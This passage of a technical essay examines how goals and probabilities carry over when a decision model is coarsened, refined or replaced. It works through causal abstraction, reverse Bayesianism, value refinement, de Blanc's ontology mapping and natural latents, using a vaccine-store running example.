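| 1 | 7.50 | Merged with −1 | Separate |
| 2 | 2.25 | Separate | Merged with −2 |

The ordinary method merges the best cause with one worth 3 less, because the two have the same observed effects and the method does not factor in how much the agent values the cause itself. Merging causes that have the same effects is safe only when the goal depends on the effects alone.

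The simulation also contains a hidden variable that influences both the cause and the effect, which makes it one of the rare exceptions to Chalupka and colleagues' theorem. The observed probability that the effect equals 1 is 0.248 whether the cause is −1 or 1. But the simulation's equations imply that *setting* the cause to −1 raises this probability to about 0.32, and setting it to 1 lowers it to about 0.19. Exceptions with measure zero are easy to build on purpose, so a designed system may also contain exact ties. The pragmatic grouping still holds here because the expected utilities under intervention are close to the observed ones.

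Kinney and Watson also reanalysed 13,140 pairs of wind and sea-temperature maps of the equatorial Pacific. The ordinary method found four wind patterns, including those that lead to El Niño (unusually warm sea) and La Niña (unusually cold sea). For the pragmatic version, they invented an agent who strongly prefers water close to 26°C. They again set the algorithm to find four patterns, but the only distinctive one was an extreme form of the westerly winds that bring El Niño. A fishing fleet that depended on cold water would need a different set of patterns from the same data.

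Kinney and Watson consider the objection that such an algorithm only reflects the agent's interests and discovers nothing about the sea. They reply that scientific discovery always serves some goal. Even if that is right, an agent whose goal may change should keep the original maps, because patterns chosen for one goal may leave out information needed for the next.

### Merging causes that have different effects

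Sometimes a modeller merges causes whose effects on the goal differ, either for simplicity or because the data came that way. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, mention total cholesterol, which is the sum of one kind that raises the risk of heart disease and another that lowers it. Setting total cholesterol to a given level has no single effect, because the effect depends on how much of each kind makes up the total. Most earlier definitions of abstraction exclude such merges.

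Xia and Bareinboim instead treat a coarse intervention as a random choice among the detailed ones it could stand for. In their main example, two insurance companies offer three plans. Plans 1 and 3 lead to a successful claim with probability 0.9, and plan 2 with probability 0.1. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive, and the coarse model records only "cheap" or "expensive". When the first company sells a cheap plan, it is plan 1 in 80% of cases, so setting the plan to "cheap" there gives a success rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The second company has the opposite habits, which gives 0.26. Since the two companies are equally common in the model, the overall rate is 0.5. (Xia and Bareinboim print 0.596, because their last step weights the companies 0.7 and 0.3.)

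The coarse model now needs an arrow directly from the company to the claim, although in the detailed model the company affects the claim only through the plan it sells. Xia and Bareinboim prove that, with this arrow added, an algorithm can build a coarse model whose answers to all coarse causal questions are consistent with the detailed model.

Correct answers to coarse questions may still lead to a poor choice. Suppose a successful claim is worth 1 and the expensive plan costs the equivalent of 0.2 more than a cheap one. The coarse model gives 0.5 for "cheap" and 0.7 for "expensive", so a customer who relies on it buys the expensive plan. Plan 1 is worth 0.9, but the coarse model doesn't offer it as a separate choice. The 0.5 is also an average over merged states, so it holds only while the companies keep their present habits.

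### Agreement on chosen queries

A coarse model need not match the detailed one on every query. Xia and Bareinboim call two models consistent for a particular query, such as the chance of a successful claim under the expensive plan, if both give the same answer to that query.

*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar idea for two models at the same level of detail. Its example is a treatment that researchers have tested in city hospitals and want to use in a rural region, where ages and air quality differ. The paper looks for a single map, possibly random, that turns the distribution after each intervention in the city into the distribution after the same intervention in the rural region. Requiring one map for all interventions is a real constraint, because a separate map for each always exists and can simply ignore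 its input and output the rural distribution. Sometimes researchers can work out the rural result of each intervention separately, but no single map gives them all. Felekis and colleagues call this the *compatibility gap*.

A weaker requirement covers only a list of queries, each pairing an intervention with the variables of interest. For each query, the map must give the right distribution for those variables after the intervention. Anything computed from that distribution, such as an expected utility, is then also correct, but Felekis and colleagues point out that the guarantee may not hold for queries outside the list.

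This suggests that a list derived from a goal should contain, for each available option, the distribution of whatever the utility depends on. If the utility depends on several variables together, the list needs their joint distribution. For example, a list with only a separate distribution for each of two batches can't distinguish the shared power line from the generator that can cool only one batch, and that difference matters to a manager who needs at least one batch to survive.

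A list made this way preserves the ranking of the available options, but it may not preserve the ranking once options are added. When no map fits exactly, Felekis and colleagues compute an interval that must contain the answer to each query, provided the target stays within the limits they assume. If the intervals for two options' expected utilities don't overlap, we can rank those options without an exact map.

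### Which actions count as interventions

All these guarantees are about interventions in a model, but the manager acts in a store. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show how much depends on the way actions are matched to interventions. They imagine a conversation about two quantities, *A* and *B*. Sofia believes that *A* causes *B*, and predicts that setting *B* to 5 will not change *A*. Omar does something that makes *B* equal to 5, but *A* changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on *A* as well, and asks him to try again. When Omar finally makes *B* equal to 5 without changing *A*, she takes this as proof that she was right.

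Sofia's prediction could not have failed, because she counted an action as "setting *B*" only if it left *A* unchanged. Under that rule, no action could refute her model even if *B* did cause *A*. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that any interpretation of actions as interventions is circular in this way if it has four properties they consider desirable. Under a circular interpretation, every causal model that fits the observed data counts as *interventionally valid*, so no experiment can refute it. They also examine five interpretations that are not circular.

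A coarse model that is a τ-abstraction can fail in the store even though the detailed model is right about every action. Suppose the air can be chilled, freezing or warm, and the vaccine survives with probability 0.95 in chilled air and 0.20 in freezing air. The coarse model merges "chilled" and "freezing" into "cold". If the only allowed interventions are to set the air to "chilled" or "warm", the coarse model can be a τ-abstraction that gives cold air a survival probability of 0.95. If a worker then packs the store with dry ice, the coarse model still classes the air as cold and predicts 0.95, but the air is freezing and the vaccine survives with probability 0.20.

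Dry ice was never an allowed intervention, as a defender of the abstraction could point out, and Beckers and Halpern make the allowed interventions part of the model for this kind of reason. But the list of allowed interventions uses the word "chilled", which the coarse model no longer contains, so a worker who has only the coarse model can't tell that dry ice is excluded. If the manager decides after each spoiled batch that the worker had not really "set the air to cold", the manager is reasoning as Sofia did and will never find the fault in the model.

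Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that successful science often avoids this problem through experimental protocols and shared background knowledge, which restrict what counts as carrying out an intervention. In the store, the manager could specify in advance that "set the air to cold" means running the refrigerator at 2 to 8 degrees. This restores a distinction that the coarse model dropped, so a batch that spoils at 5 degrees counts as evidence against the model.

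## Giving value to distinctions the old model lacked

When a finer model divides one state into several, someone has to decide what each new state is worth. The manager's original goal gave intact vaccine a value of 1 and did not distinguish full-strength from weakened vaccine. The comparison of the refrigerator with the freezer used a value of 1.1 for full-strength vaccine and 0.6 for weakened vaccine.

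The simplest method is to copy the old value, so both strengths get 1. This keeps the ranking of all lotteries, but it assumes that strength doesn't matter, when the manager has to decide whether it does.

Jeffrey and Bolker's averaging rule asks for less. The new values only have to average to the old one, weighted by probability. If the manager thinks that 80% of intact vaccine is at full strength, the values *x* for full strength and *y* for weakened must satisfy

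0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 1.

Any value of *x* gives a solution if *y* = 5 − 4*x*. The table shows three of these solutions applied to the refrigerator (option A), the freezer (option B) and a new option C, a laboratory cooler that spoils more batches but never weakens one.

| Full strength, weakened | A: 90% intact, 80% of it at full strength | B: 95% intact, 40% of it at full strength | C: 80% intact, all of it at full strength |
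|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1.1, 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 1.25, 0 | 0.90 | 0.475 | 1.00 |

Each solution ranks a different option first. Option A scores 0.90 in every row because its vaccine has the same 80–20 mix as the constraint, and only options with that mix are sure to keep their old value. B falls behind A once full-strength vaccine is worth about 0.13 more than weakened vaccine, so even a modest preference for strength reverses the original ranking.

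The weights in the constraint are also debatable. A manager who had always used the freezer would start from 0.4*x* + 0.6*y* = 1, which rules out 1.1 and 0.6. The old goal therefore doesn't determine the new one, though economists and philosophers have proposed principles that narrow the choice.

### Reverse Bayesianism

In ordinary Bayesian learning, a person rules out some states and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) describes the reverse process, in which someone becomes aware of new states. The old states give up some probability to the new ones, and the ratios among the old states stay fixed. If the manager assigns probability 0.6 to intact vaccine and 0.4 to spoiled vaccine, and then assigns 0.1 to a newly imagined burglary, the first two fall to 0.54 and 0.36.

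In Karni and Vierø's model, a state specifies which consequence each available act would have. Two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9, of which five are new. Discovering a third act instead raises it to 2³ = 8 by splitting each old state in two, according to what the new act would lead to. When old states only split, they still share all the probability between them, so keeping the ratios of their probabilities means that each old state keeps its total probability.

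The rule doesn't determine how an old state's probability divides among its parts, or how much a new state receives. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory has a similar gap, because it does not determine the probabilities a person starts with.

A separate axiom about values, *invariant risk preferences*, requires a person to keep the same ranking of lotteries over the consequences that appear on both the old list and the new one. This doesn't help with the vaccine's strength, because the laboratory test splits "intact" into "full strength" and "weakened." Only "spoiled" is on both lists, so there is nothing to rank.

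The rule for beliefs also has counterexamples. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, by Steele and Stefánsson, describes someone who knows that a cinema will show a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. The person then realises that the language could be easy or difficult. They expect easy language because they consider the cinema's owner simple-minded, and they associate easy language with thrillers. A thriller now seems more likely relative to a comedy than before, although the new distinction only split the old possibilities.

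A defender of reverse Bayesianism could reply that the cinema-goer should have expected a thriller all along. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the cinema-goer could not have made that inference before thinking of language difficulty. Another defence divides the change into two steps. Awareness grows first, with the ratios fixed, and ordinary learning follows. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) develops a rule of this kind, which reduces to reverse Bayesianism when the second step changes nothing. Steele and Stefánsson object that the cinema-goer has no new evidence to learn from in the second step. They grant that reverse Bayesianism may be defensible within the restricted models its advocates use.

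Schipper (2025) proposes a larger departure, in which someone who is even slightly less than fully confident in their old probabilities may replace them when they become aware of something new.

### When two descriptions come apart

Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* raises a different problem. You are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear singing in the shower. You give probability 0.5 to "the landlord is singing" and 0.5 to "Bob is singing", so you also give 0.5 to "a tenant is singing". Then you realise that there may be a second tenant. If you keep the old ratio between "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing", their probabilities stay equal, and the probability that the second tenant is singing has to be zero.

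Steele and Stefánsson restrict their rule to cases where the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison. This lets "a tenant" become more probable than "Bob", and requires only that Bob and the landlord stay equally probable, perhaps at 0.4 each with 0.2 for the second tenant. But Mahtani has another case with the same structure. A fair coin is about to be tossed, and you assume that the tails side always shows a lion. You then discover that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The restricted rule requires heads and the lion to stay equally probable, so any probability for Stonehenge pushes heads below 0.5, even though the coin is still fair. A rule based only on which possibilities overlap can't give the natural answer in both cases.

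Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that a theory must first explain how a person's set of possibilities changes, and only then can it give a rule, such as reverse Bayesianism, for extending beliefs to the new set.

Values have the same ambiguity. Before the laboratory test, the manager took "intact" and "full strength" to mean the same thing, and valued vaccine in that state at 1. If that value belonged to "intact", the new values must average to 1. If it belonged to "full strength", then full-strength vaccine stays at 1, weakened vaccine might get 0.5, and intact vaccine is now worth 0.9 on average. Both descriptions applied to the same states in the old model, so the model can't be used to tell which reading is right. Whether the averaging constraint applies therefore depends on a decision about which description the old value was for.

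### Dietrich's three rules

Dietrich lets outcomes split as well as states, and so needs a rule for utilities. Six axioms lead to three rules for any change of awareness:

1. The utilities of outcomes that appear in both models change only by a positive affine transformation.
2. The probabilities of events that appear in both models change only in proportion.
3. Enough events have probabilities that never change, which serve as known risks.

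Suppose the manager also values an insurance refund at 0.5 and a fine at −1, with spoiled vaccine at 0. All three outcomes survive the laboratory test, so under the first rule the gap between the fine and spoiled vaccine must remain twice the gap between spoiled vaccine and the refund. If only two outcomes survived, the rule would fix only their order. When an outcome splits, the rule doesn't limit the values of its parts, so the two strengths could be worth 3 and 2, or −3 and −2, though neither pair averages to 1.

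Dietrich finds that surviving outcomes cannot always keep one permanent utility each. For example, someone might use three models, each covering two of three issues (health, money and reputation). Each issue has a good and a bad outcome. In the first model, the gap in utility between good and bad is the same for health as for money. In the second, it is the same for health as for reputation. In the third, it is twice as large for money as for reputation. Any two models share only two outcomes, ranked the same way in both, so the first rule holds, but no single set of utilities fits all three models.

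The second rule is close to reverse Bayesianism, so the cinema example counts against it too. "Thriller" and "comedy" are events in both models, and the ratio of their probabilities changes.

### Reflection principles

In their book *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson propose two principles that constrain what a person may *expect* to think after becoming more aware. London and Mohseni (2025) describe both in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. *Awareness reflection* requires a person's present probability for a proposition to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. *Preference awareness reflection* requires that they not expect their ranking of options to change.

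London and Mohseni add a version for values. Suppose an agent will divide an act *A* into two finer acts with values *u*₁ and *u*₂, and let *q* be the probability of the first given *A*. The agent doesn't yet know these numbers, but has a probability distribution over them. The *refinement reflection principle* requires

present value of *A* = expected value of [*qu*₁ + (1 − *q*)*u*₂].

This principle is weaker than the averaging constraint. The manager may think that the average value of intact vaccine after the test is equally likely to be 1.2 or 0.8. Neither result satisfies 0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 1, but their expectation is 1, so the principle allows both. It doesn't allow the manager to use 1 today while being sure that the value will fall to 0.8.

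London and Mohseni's agent can average over discoveries it can't yet imagine, because it needs only probabilities for the values that might result, not a description of the discovery. Karni and Vierø (2016) likewise assign utility to consequences that a person cannot yet describe. Both approaches still need some basis for these probabilities and utilities, such as how earlier discoveries turned out.

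### The expected gain from refining values

Using this principle, London and Mohseni prove that it pays to refine one's values before acting. Suppose *A* is at present the best act, refining it costs nothing, and both finer acts have positive probability. Suppose also that the agent thinks *u*₁ and *u*₂ might differ. The expected value of the best act after refinement is then strictly higher than the value of *A* now. The proof has four steps:

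1. After refining, the agent can choose either finer act, so the best act is worth at least the larger of *u*₁ and *u*₂.
2. The larger of two numbers is never below their weighted average, and it is above the average if the numbers differ and both weights are positive.
3. Since the agent gives some probability to a difference, the expected value of the larger number exceeds the expected value of the average.
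4. By the reflection principle, the expected value of the average is the present value of *A*.

For example, the refrigerator is worth 0.90, and the manager has never thought about whether to set it to 3 or 7 degrees. Suppose one setting turns out to be worth 1.0 and the other 0.8, and a manager who ignored the dial would be equally likely to use either. Thinking about the dial before setting it raises the expected value from 0.90 to 1.0.

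The first step requires that the agent can choose between the finer acts. The manager can choose a setting but not whether a particular batch is weakened. London and Mohseni acknowledge that an agent's control may be less precise than its descriptions. Learning about strength can still help if it leads the manager to switch from the freezer to the refrigerator. If reflection holds for every option, the expected gain from learning is never negative, but it may be zero.

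The theorem also measures the gain by the agent's new values. Suppose both settings are equally good, but the manager deliberates and mistakenly values one at 1.0 and the other at 0.8. All the assumptions can hold, and the expected gain is still 0.1 by the manager's reckoning, but the vaccine doesn't benefit. London and Mohseni have in mind changes that make existing commitments more precise, but their formal assumptions don't rule out other kinds.

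If each refinement has a fixed cost and the expected gains shrink towards zero, the agent should keep refining as long as the next gain is at least the cost. If the cost is 0.03 and the gains are 0.10, 0.04, 0.01 and less after that, the manager should refine twice, for a net gain of 0.08.

Refinement can also help people whose goals seem opposed. In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. At first they see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it, and a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other. Then they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. If they care about nothing else, cutting the orange in half gives each of them half of what they want, while giving the arborist all the seeds and the baker all the rind gives each of them everything they want.

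London and Mohseni extend this to *Nash bargaining*, in which two parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains. They conclude that both parties expect to do better if they might weight the parts of the prize differently. But they assume in their proof that making more deals possible never hurts either party, which isn't always true in Nash bargaining. Suppose the best deal gives each party 0.75, and a new one gives them 1 and 0.7. The product rises from 0.5625 to 0.7, so they choose the new deal and the second party ends up worse off. The arborist and the baker both gain, but the general result needs a further argument.

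A related theorem concerns zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Refining one player's act raises the expected total payoff in the best equilibrium, provided the players think the refined game might not be zero-sum. The theorem doesn't apply to chess or poker, where the rules keep the game zero-sum. It also relies on common knowledge of the players' beliefs, and London and Mohseni expect that the gains may be smaller without it.

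### When an earlier choice can stand

A manager who learns of a new distinction may have to reconsider earlier choices. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, give two conditions under which the best choice in a small model remains part of the best plan in a complete one. Let *r* be the utility of everything the small model covers and *n* the utility of everything it omits.

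- Total utility has the form *u* = *r* + *n* + *krn* for some constant *k*, with 1 + *kr* and 1 + *kn* always positive. Here *n* may depend only on events and decisions that the small model omits.
- The events that the small model covers are statistically independent of those it omits.

If *k* is zero, utility is a simple sum, and maximising *r* is right even without independence. Otherwise, the first condition gives

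1 + *ku* = (1 + *kr*)(1 + *kn*).

Because the two factors are independent, the expected value of their product is the product of their expected values. The second factor is positive and doesn't depend on any choice within the small model, so it can't change which of those choices is best. Grant and Quiggin give the example of someone who adds up sums of money and whose attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how much they already have, for whom *k* = −1.

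Suppose the manager doesn't know that the company has a second store. One intact batch is worth 1, and a second adds only 0.2, so *k* is −0.8. The manager can rely on mains power, which holds with probability 0.60, or on a generator, which works with probability 0.55 whatever happens to the mains. Mains power has the higher expected utility in the small model, which leaves out the second store. The second store's batch survives with probability 0.60, and the table shows the total expected utility for two ways of powering that store.

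| Power for the second store | Manager uses the mains | Manager uses the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Its own independent supply | 0.912 | 0.886 |
| The same mains | 0.720 | 0.886 |

If the supply is independent, the manager's choice stays the same. If the mains are shared, both batches survive or spoil together when the manager uses the mains too, so the generator is better. The discovery of the vaccine's strength fails the first condition instead, because strength depends on the choice between the refrigerator and the freezer, which the small model already covers.

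If both conditions hold each time awareness grows, the agent never has to regret an earlier choice, except because of new information about which events occurred. Grant and Quiggin infer that making someone more aware would then only add to the work of deciding. They overlook the value of new decisions. The manager may be right to keep the refrigerator and still gain by discovering an unrelated way to improve the business.

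Grant and Quiggin call their conditions "quite stringent". The manager also can't check these conditions from within the small model, because they refer to events the manager hasn't considered. In Grant and Quiggin's framework, the manager can't even be certain that such events exist, although past surprises can be a good reason to suspect that they do.

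## Carrying a goal into a model with different states

Replacing a model's states produces new states that each overlap several old ones, like the store's bands of hours above 8 degrees, so a new state can't simply take the value of an old one. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* raises the same problem when it considers whether an agent that rebuilds its own model can safely translate its goals from the old, less reliable model to the new one.

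### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc translates each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old model and gives the new state the average utility under that distribution. The method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to its next state, and that state produces an observation. A model consists of a transition matrix *Tˣ* for each action *x*, which gives the chance of each next state, and an output matrix *A*, which gives the chance of each observation in each state. The old and new models must have the same actions and observations.

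Let the subscript 0 mark the old model and 1 the new one. The map φ is a matrix with one column for each new state, listing the probabilities of the old states it might correspond to. New state *j* then has the utility

*U*′(*j*) = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ*U*(*i*).

Each column adds up to 1, so replacing *U* with *aU* + *b* turns *U*′ into *aU*′ + *b*, and the choice of scale makes no difference.

De Blanc wants φ to be as close as possible to an isomorphism, an exact one-to-one match between states that preserves every probability. A second map, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, goes from old states to new ones. As in bisimulation, each model should be able to simulate the other. To predict an action's effect in the new model, for example, one can translate the present state into old terms with φ, apply the old transition matrix, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. De Blanc looks for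 the two maps that minimise

Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹).

Here *D* is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, added up over the columns. For a true distribution *p* and an approximation *q*, it is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), which is zero if the two agree and infinite if *q* rules out something that *p* allows. The first two terms measure how well the old model predicts the new model's transitions and observations, and the last two measure the reverse. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in the second and fourth terms, which makes the matrices the wrong shape. The version here follows the accompanying prose.)

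If the fit is perfect, and translating an old state into the new model and back always returns the same state, then φ*T*₁ˣ = *T*₀ˣφ for every action. Every sequence of actions therefore has the same expected utility in both models when they start from matching points.

### A corridor that is longer than expected

De Blanc tests the method on an agent in a corridor of four locations. The agent can move left or right, and stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the locations, from left to right, have utilities 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations.

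De Blanc used hill climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements. This is φ from the best of ten runs, with each column of the matrix written as a row:

| New location | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new utilities are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent still heads for the right-hand end. Its plan has to change, because crossing the corridor now takes four steps instead of three.

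The ends match because of their observations. Only the last location in each corridor produces the observation "right end", so in the second term of the criterion, new location 5 contributes −ln of the probability that φ gives to old location 4. This contribution is zero only if that probability is 1. In the same way, the observations match the two left ends and confine the three inner locations of the new corridor to old locations 2 and 3.

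The movements determine the rest of the mapping. If φ sent the middle location entirely to old location 2, the old model would predict that one step left reaches the end of the corridor, but the agent would still be one step short of it. The divergence penalises such confident errors heavily, so an even split between old locations 2 and 3 gives a lower divergence.

De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is roughly true of the old inner locations, where the round trip ends at the starting location about 85% of the time. But a round trip from the new middle location ends there only 27.6% of the time, because a model with four states can't represent five states separately.

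### What the search can miss

The criterion contains no utilities, so a map can fit perfectly and still reverse the goal. Suppose a store has two cold rooms that behave identically and give the same readings. The only action is to carry the vaccine to the other room, and the manager wants it in the left one. Swapping the rooms in both maps leaves all four terms unchanged, but the manager would then carry the vaccine out of the left room. De Blanc deliberately makes the labels of states irrelevant to the choice of map, and here only the labels distinguish the two rooms.

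Hill climbing can also stop before it finds the best map. De Blanc's program found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves, and even the best published result isn't the best possible. Its φ⁻¹ gives old location 2 a 0.014 chance of being the new left end. We can reduce this chance to zero by matching each old inner location to its nearest new one with probability 0.71 and to the middle with probability 0.29. Together with an exactly even split in φ, this lowers the criterion from about 6.88 to 6.79. The improvement doesn't affect the corridor goal, but in other problems two local optima could give the agent different goals.

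The method also becomes intractable for large models. Each map between a store with 16 states and one with 24 has 384 entries, and each map between two models with forty yes-or-no features apiece has about 10²⁴. De Blanc acknowledges this, calls the method ad hoc, and leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors, actions or time steps change.

Sometimes the search is unnecessary because the evidence for a new theory also supplies the map. For example, special relativity came with a new rule for adding velocities that nearly agrees with the old one at low speeds.

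### Values between the old ones

A map that sends each new state to a single old one can make utility rise in jumps when it should rise smoothly. Suppose an agent wants to be as far right as possible, so its four locations have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3. It then learns that each location consists of ten smaller ones, which inherit the original location's utility. Starting from the left end of the second group of ten, the agent gains nothing from its first nine steps to the right and a whole unit from the tenth. Engineers call this kind of artefact *aliasing*. A more natural translation of the original goal would give every step a small gain.

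One reply is that φ can be stochastic, so its probabilities can shift gradually from one old location to the next. In the five-location corridor, the utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 1, 1.495, 2 and 3, so the middle location's utility is about halfway between those of its neighbours. But this happens because an even split predicts the agent's movements best. The criterion doesn't require φ to change gradually in other models.

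De Blanc's method also can't produce a value outside the old range, because each new value is an average of old ones. If intact vaccine was worth 1 and nothing was worth more, no map can give full-strength vaccine a value of 1.1. The averaging constraint from the Jeffrey–Bolker framework allows 1.1 because it makes each old value an average of new ones. De Blanc's method satisfies that constraint only approximately. If we average the new corridor utilities with the published φ⁻¹, the two old inner locations get values of 1.12 and 1.85 instead of 1 and 2.

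Another way to avoid the staircase is to keep the averaging constraint and choose the utility function that is most probable under a prior among those that satisfy it. The prior might favour functions that change little between neighbouring states, respect the new model's symmetries or can be computed by a short program. But whoever writes the prior then decides how the goal extends to the new model. A preference for smoothness suits the corridor but would be a mistake for a vaccine that spoils abruptly at a certain temperature.

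### An agent that never changes its model

An agent that reasons by Bayes' rule from a fixed prior never replaces its ontology. The prior contains every hypothesis the agent will ever consider, and evidence only moves probability among them. If the goal assigns utilities under all these hypotheses, it can't become undefined.

The loss depends on which models the prior contains. Suppose the corridor agent can consider only models with four locations, but these can include moves that fail at random. Crossing takes four steps instead of three, so the agent concludes that each move fails a quarter of the time. It then puts the chance of crossing within four steps at 0.74, although success is certain. It would therefore choose a reward of 0.8 for not trying over a reward of 1 for crossing in time. It still knows which end it wants to reach, unlike the diamond-maker, which values only the diamonds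 in an imagined universe.

A richer prior would include the five-location model, but then the programmers would need to define the goal in that model too. De Blanc suggests writing the utility function for one understandable model and translating it automatically into all the others before switching the agent on. The agent then never faces a crisis, but its programmers have to solve the same translation problem in advance, for models they may not understand.

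### Changes of detail and harder changes

The difficulty of a translation depends on how the two models are related. Pärnpuu distinguishes three kinds of change in a model's level of detail:

- **Simple reduction.** A *bridge law* links each term of one theory to a term of the other, as in the molecular theory of heat. If a bridge law assigns every new state to one old state, φ has a single 1 in each column and the new model is a refinement.
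- **Multiple realizability.** One old category covers many kinds of new state. Different combinations of genes can produce blue eyes, for example, and different patterns of brain activity can amount to pain. φ can still send them all to the same old state, but an agent that knows only one of the combinations won't notice that its list is incomplete.
- **Incommensurability.** The two theories' concepts have no logical connection. Pärnpuu takes this idea from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend. Newton's and Einstein's theories both explain the motion of the planets, but "mass" means something different in each, and only the observations are common to both.

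Pärnpuu thinks that more data can help with some cases of multiple realizability, but that with incommensurable theories an agent has to understand the theory behind the concepts. De Blanc's method requires only that the models share actions and observations, so one could run it even on incommensurable models. But a search for the best φ will return a map for any two models, however unrelated, so one also has to check how low the criterion is at that map.

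Pärnpuu separates these cases from changes of *context*, in which the level of detail stays the same but the agent learns more about its surroundings. In a variation on de Blanc's corridor, the agent moves along the second row of a four-by-four grid and wants to reach the right-hand end. The top row then turns out to have a fifth square. The agent can't reach that square, and it is unclear whether the end of its own row still counts as the right-hand end.

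For such cases, Pärnpuu suggests simulating the agent with and without the wider context and keeping the version that achieves the goal more often. This gives a sensible answer in the grid, where the agent would settle for the end of its own row. But the test favours whichever interpretation of the goal is easiest to achieve. By the same test, the store manager should count vaccine as safe whenever the thermometer shows "cold", since an ice cube can always produce that reading.

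### Natural latents

When two theories share only their observations, some of their hidden quantities may still have to match, as the temperature of a gas at equilibrium does. To prove this, Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations *X*₁ and *X*₂ but explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. Bob may use any latent that makes *X*₁ and *X*₂ independent once its value is known. Alice has a guarantee that her latent Λ is a function of Bob's, whichever he uses, if hers is a *natural latent*, with the same two properties as the temperature:

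- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent.
- **Redundancy:** *X*₁ alone determines Λ, and so does *X*₂ alone.

The guarantee follows because Alice can compute Λ from either observation. Given the value of Bob's latent, the two observations are independent, so the value of Λ computed from *X*₁ is independent of the value computed from *X*₂. The two values always agree, which is possible only if Λ is constant given Bob's latent, so Bob's latent determines Λ.

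The converse also holds. Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent, because the two are independent once either is known. So if Λ is a function of every latent Bob might use, it must be a function of *X*₁ alone and also of *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

In practice the conditions hold only approximately. Let ε_med be the information, in bits, that *X*₁ and *X*₂ still share once Bob's latent is known, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty about Λ that either observation leaves. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob's latent leaves at most

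ε_med + 2ε_red

bits of uncertainty about Λ. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter proof by algebra. We can see where the terms come from by asking how much of the remaining uncertainty *X*₁ would remove. What it would not remove is at most ε_red. What it would remove is at most the information that *X*₁ shares with *X*₂ and Λ together, which is at most ε_med + ε_red.

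In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The coin's bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Λ is the side that came up more often in the first batch. Someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ. The two batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The formula then limits the uncertainty about Λ to about 0.12 bits for someone who knows only the bias. Because the first batch determines Λ exactly, counting the two redundancy errors separately reduces this limit to 0.058 bits. With *h* bits of uncertainty, the best guess is wrong at most *h*/2 of the time, so someone who knows the bias can guess Λ with an error rate of at most about 3%.

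### Whether a goal has to be natural

Carol's majority fails mediation, because knowing which side won doesn't make the two batches independent, so it isn't a natural latent. It still carries over, because a goal doesn't have to explain the observations and redundancy is enough. Wentworth and Lorell's claim that only natural latents are guaranteed to carry over applies to latents that already satisfy mediation.

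The manager can therefore test a goal by asking whether either of two separate parts of the world would be enough to tell if the goal has been met. "The batch did not freeze" passes if a few vials from either half of the batch would show it. "Vial 7 is intact" fails, because the other vials may give no evidence of a crack in that one. A goal that fails is not guaranteed to translate into every adequate model, but it may still translate into a particular one, such as a new model that records the state of vial 7. If both agents observe vial 7 directly and the goal depends only on what they see, no translation is needed.

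Most goals probably need a separate check for each of their parts. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, everyday concepts such as cars and trees probably involve several latents that satisfy different conditions.

*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* shows that exact redundancy is also fragile. If we link each value of *X*₁ to every value of *X*₂ that can occur with it, any quantity that each observation determines on its own must be the same for all linked values. The most detailed such quantity is therefore the connected group that the values belong to. Suppose two thermometers each show "cold" or "warm" equally often. If they always agree, there are two groups, and each thermometer determines whether the store is cold. If a random reading replaces the second thermometer's reading 1% of the time, all four combinations can occur and all the values join into one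 group. The thermometers then have no informative quantity that both determine exactly, although their readings still share 0.955 bits. The approximate theorem handles this case well, because the second reading leaves only about 0.045 bits of uncertainty about the first.

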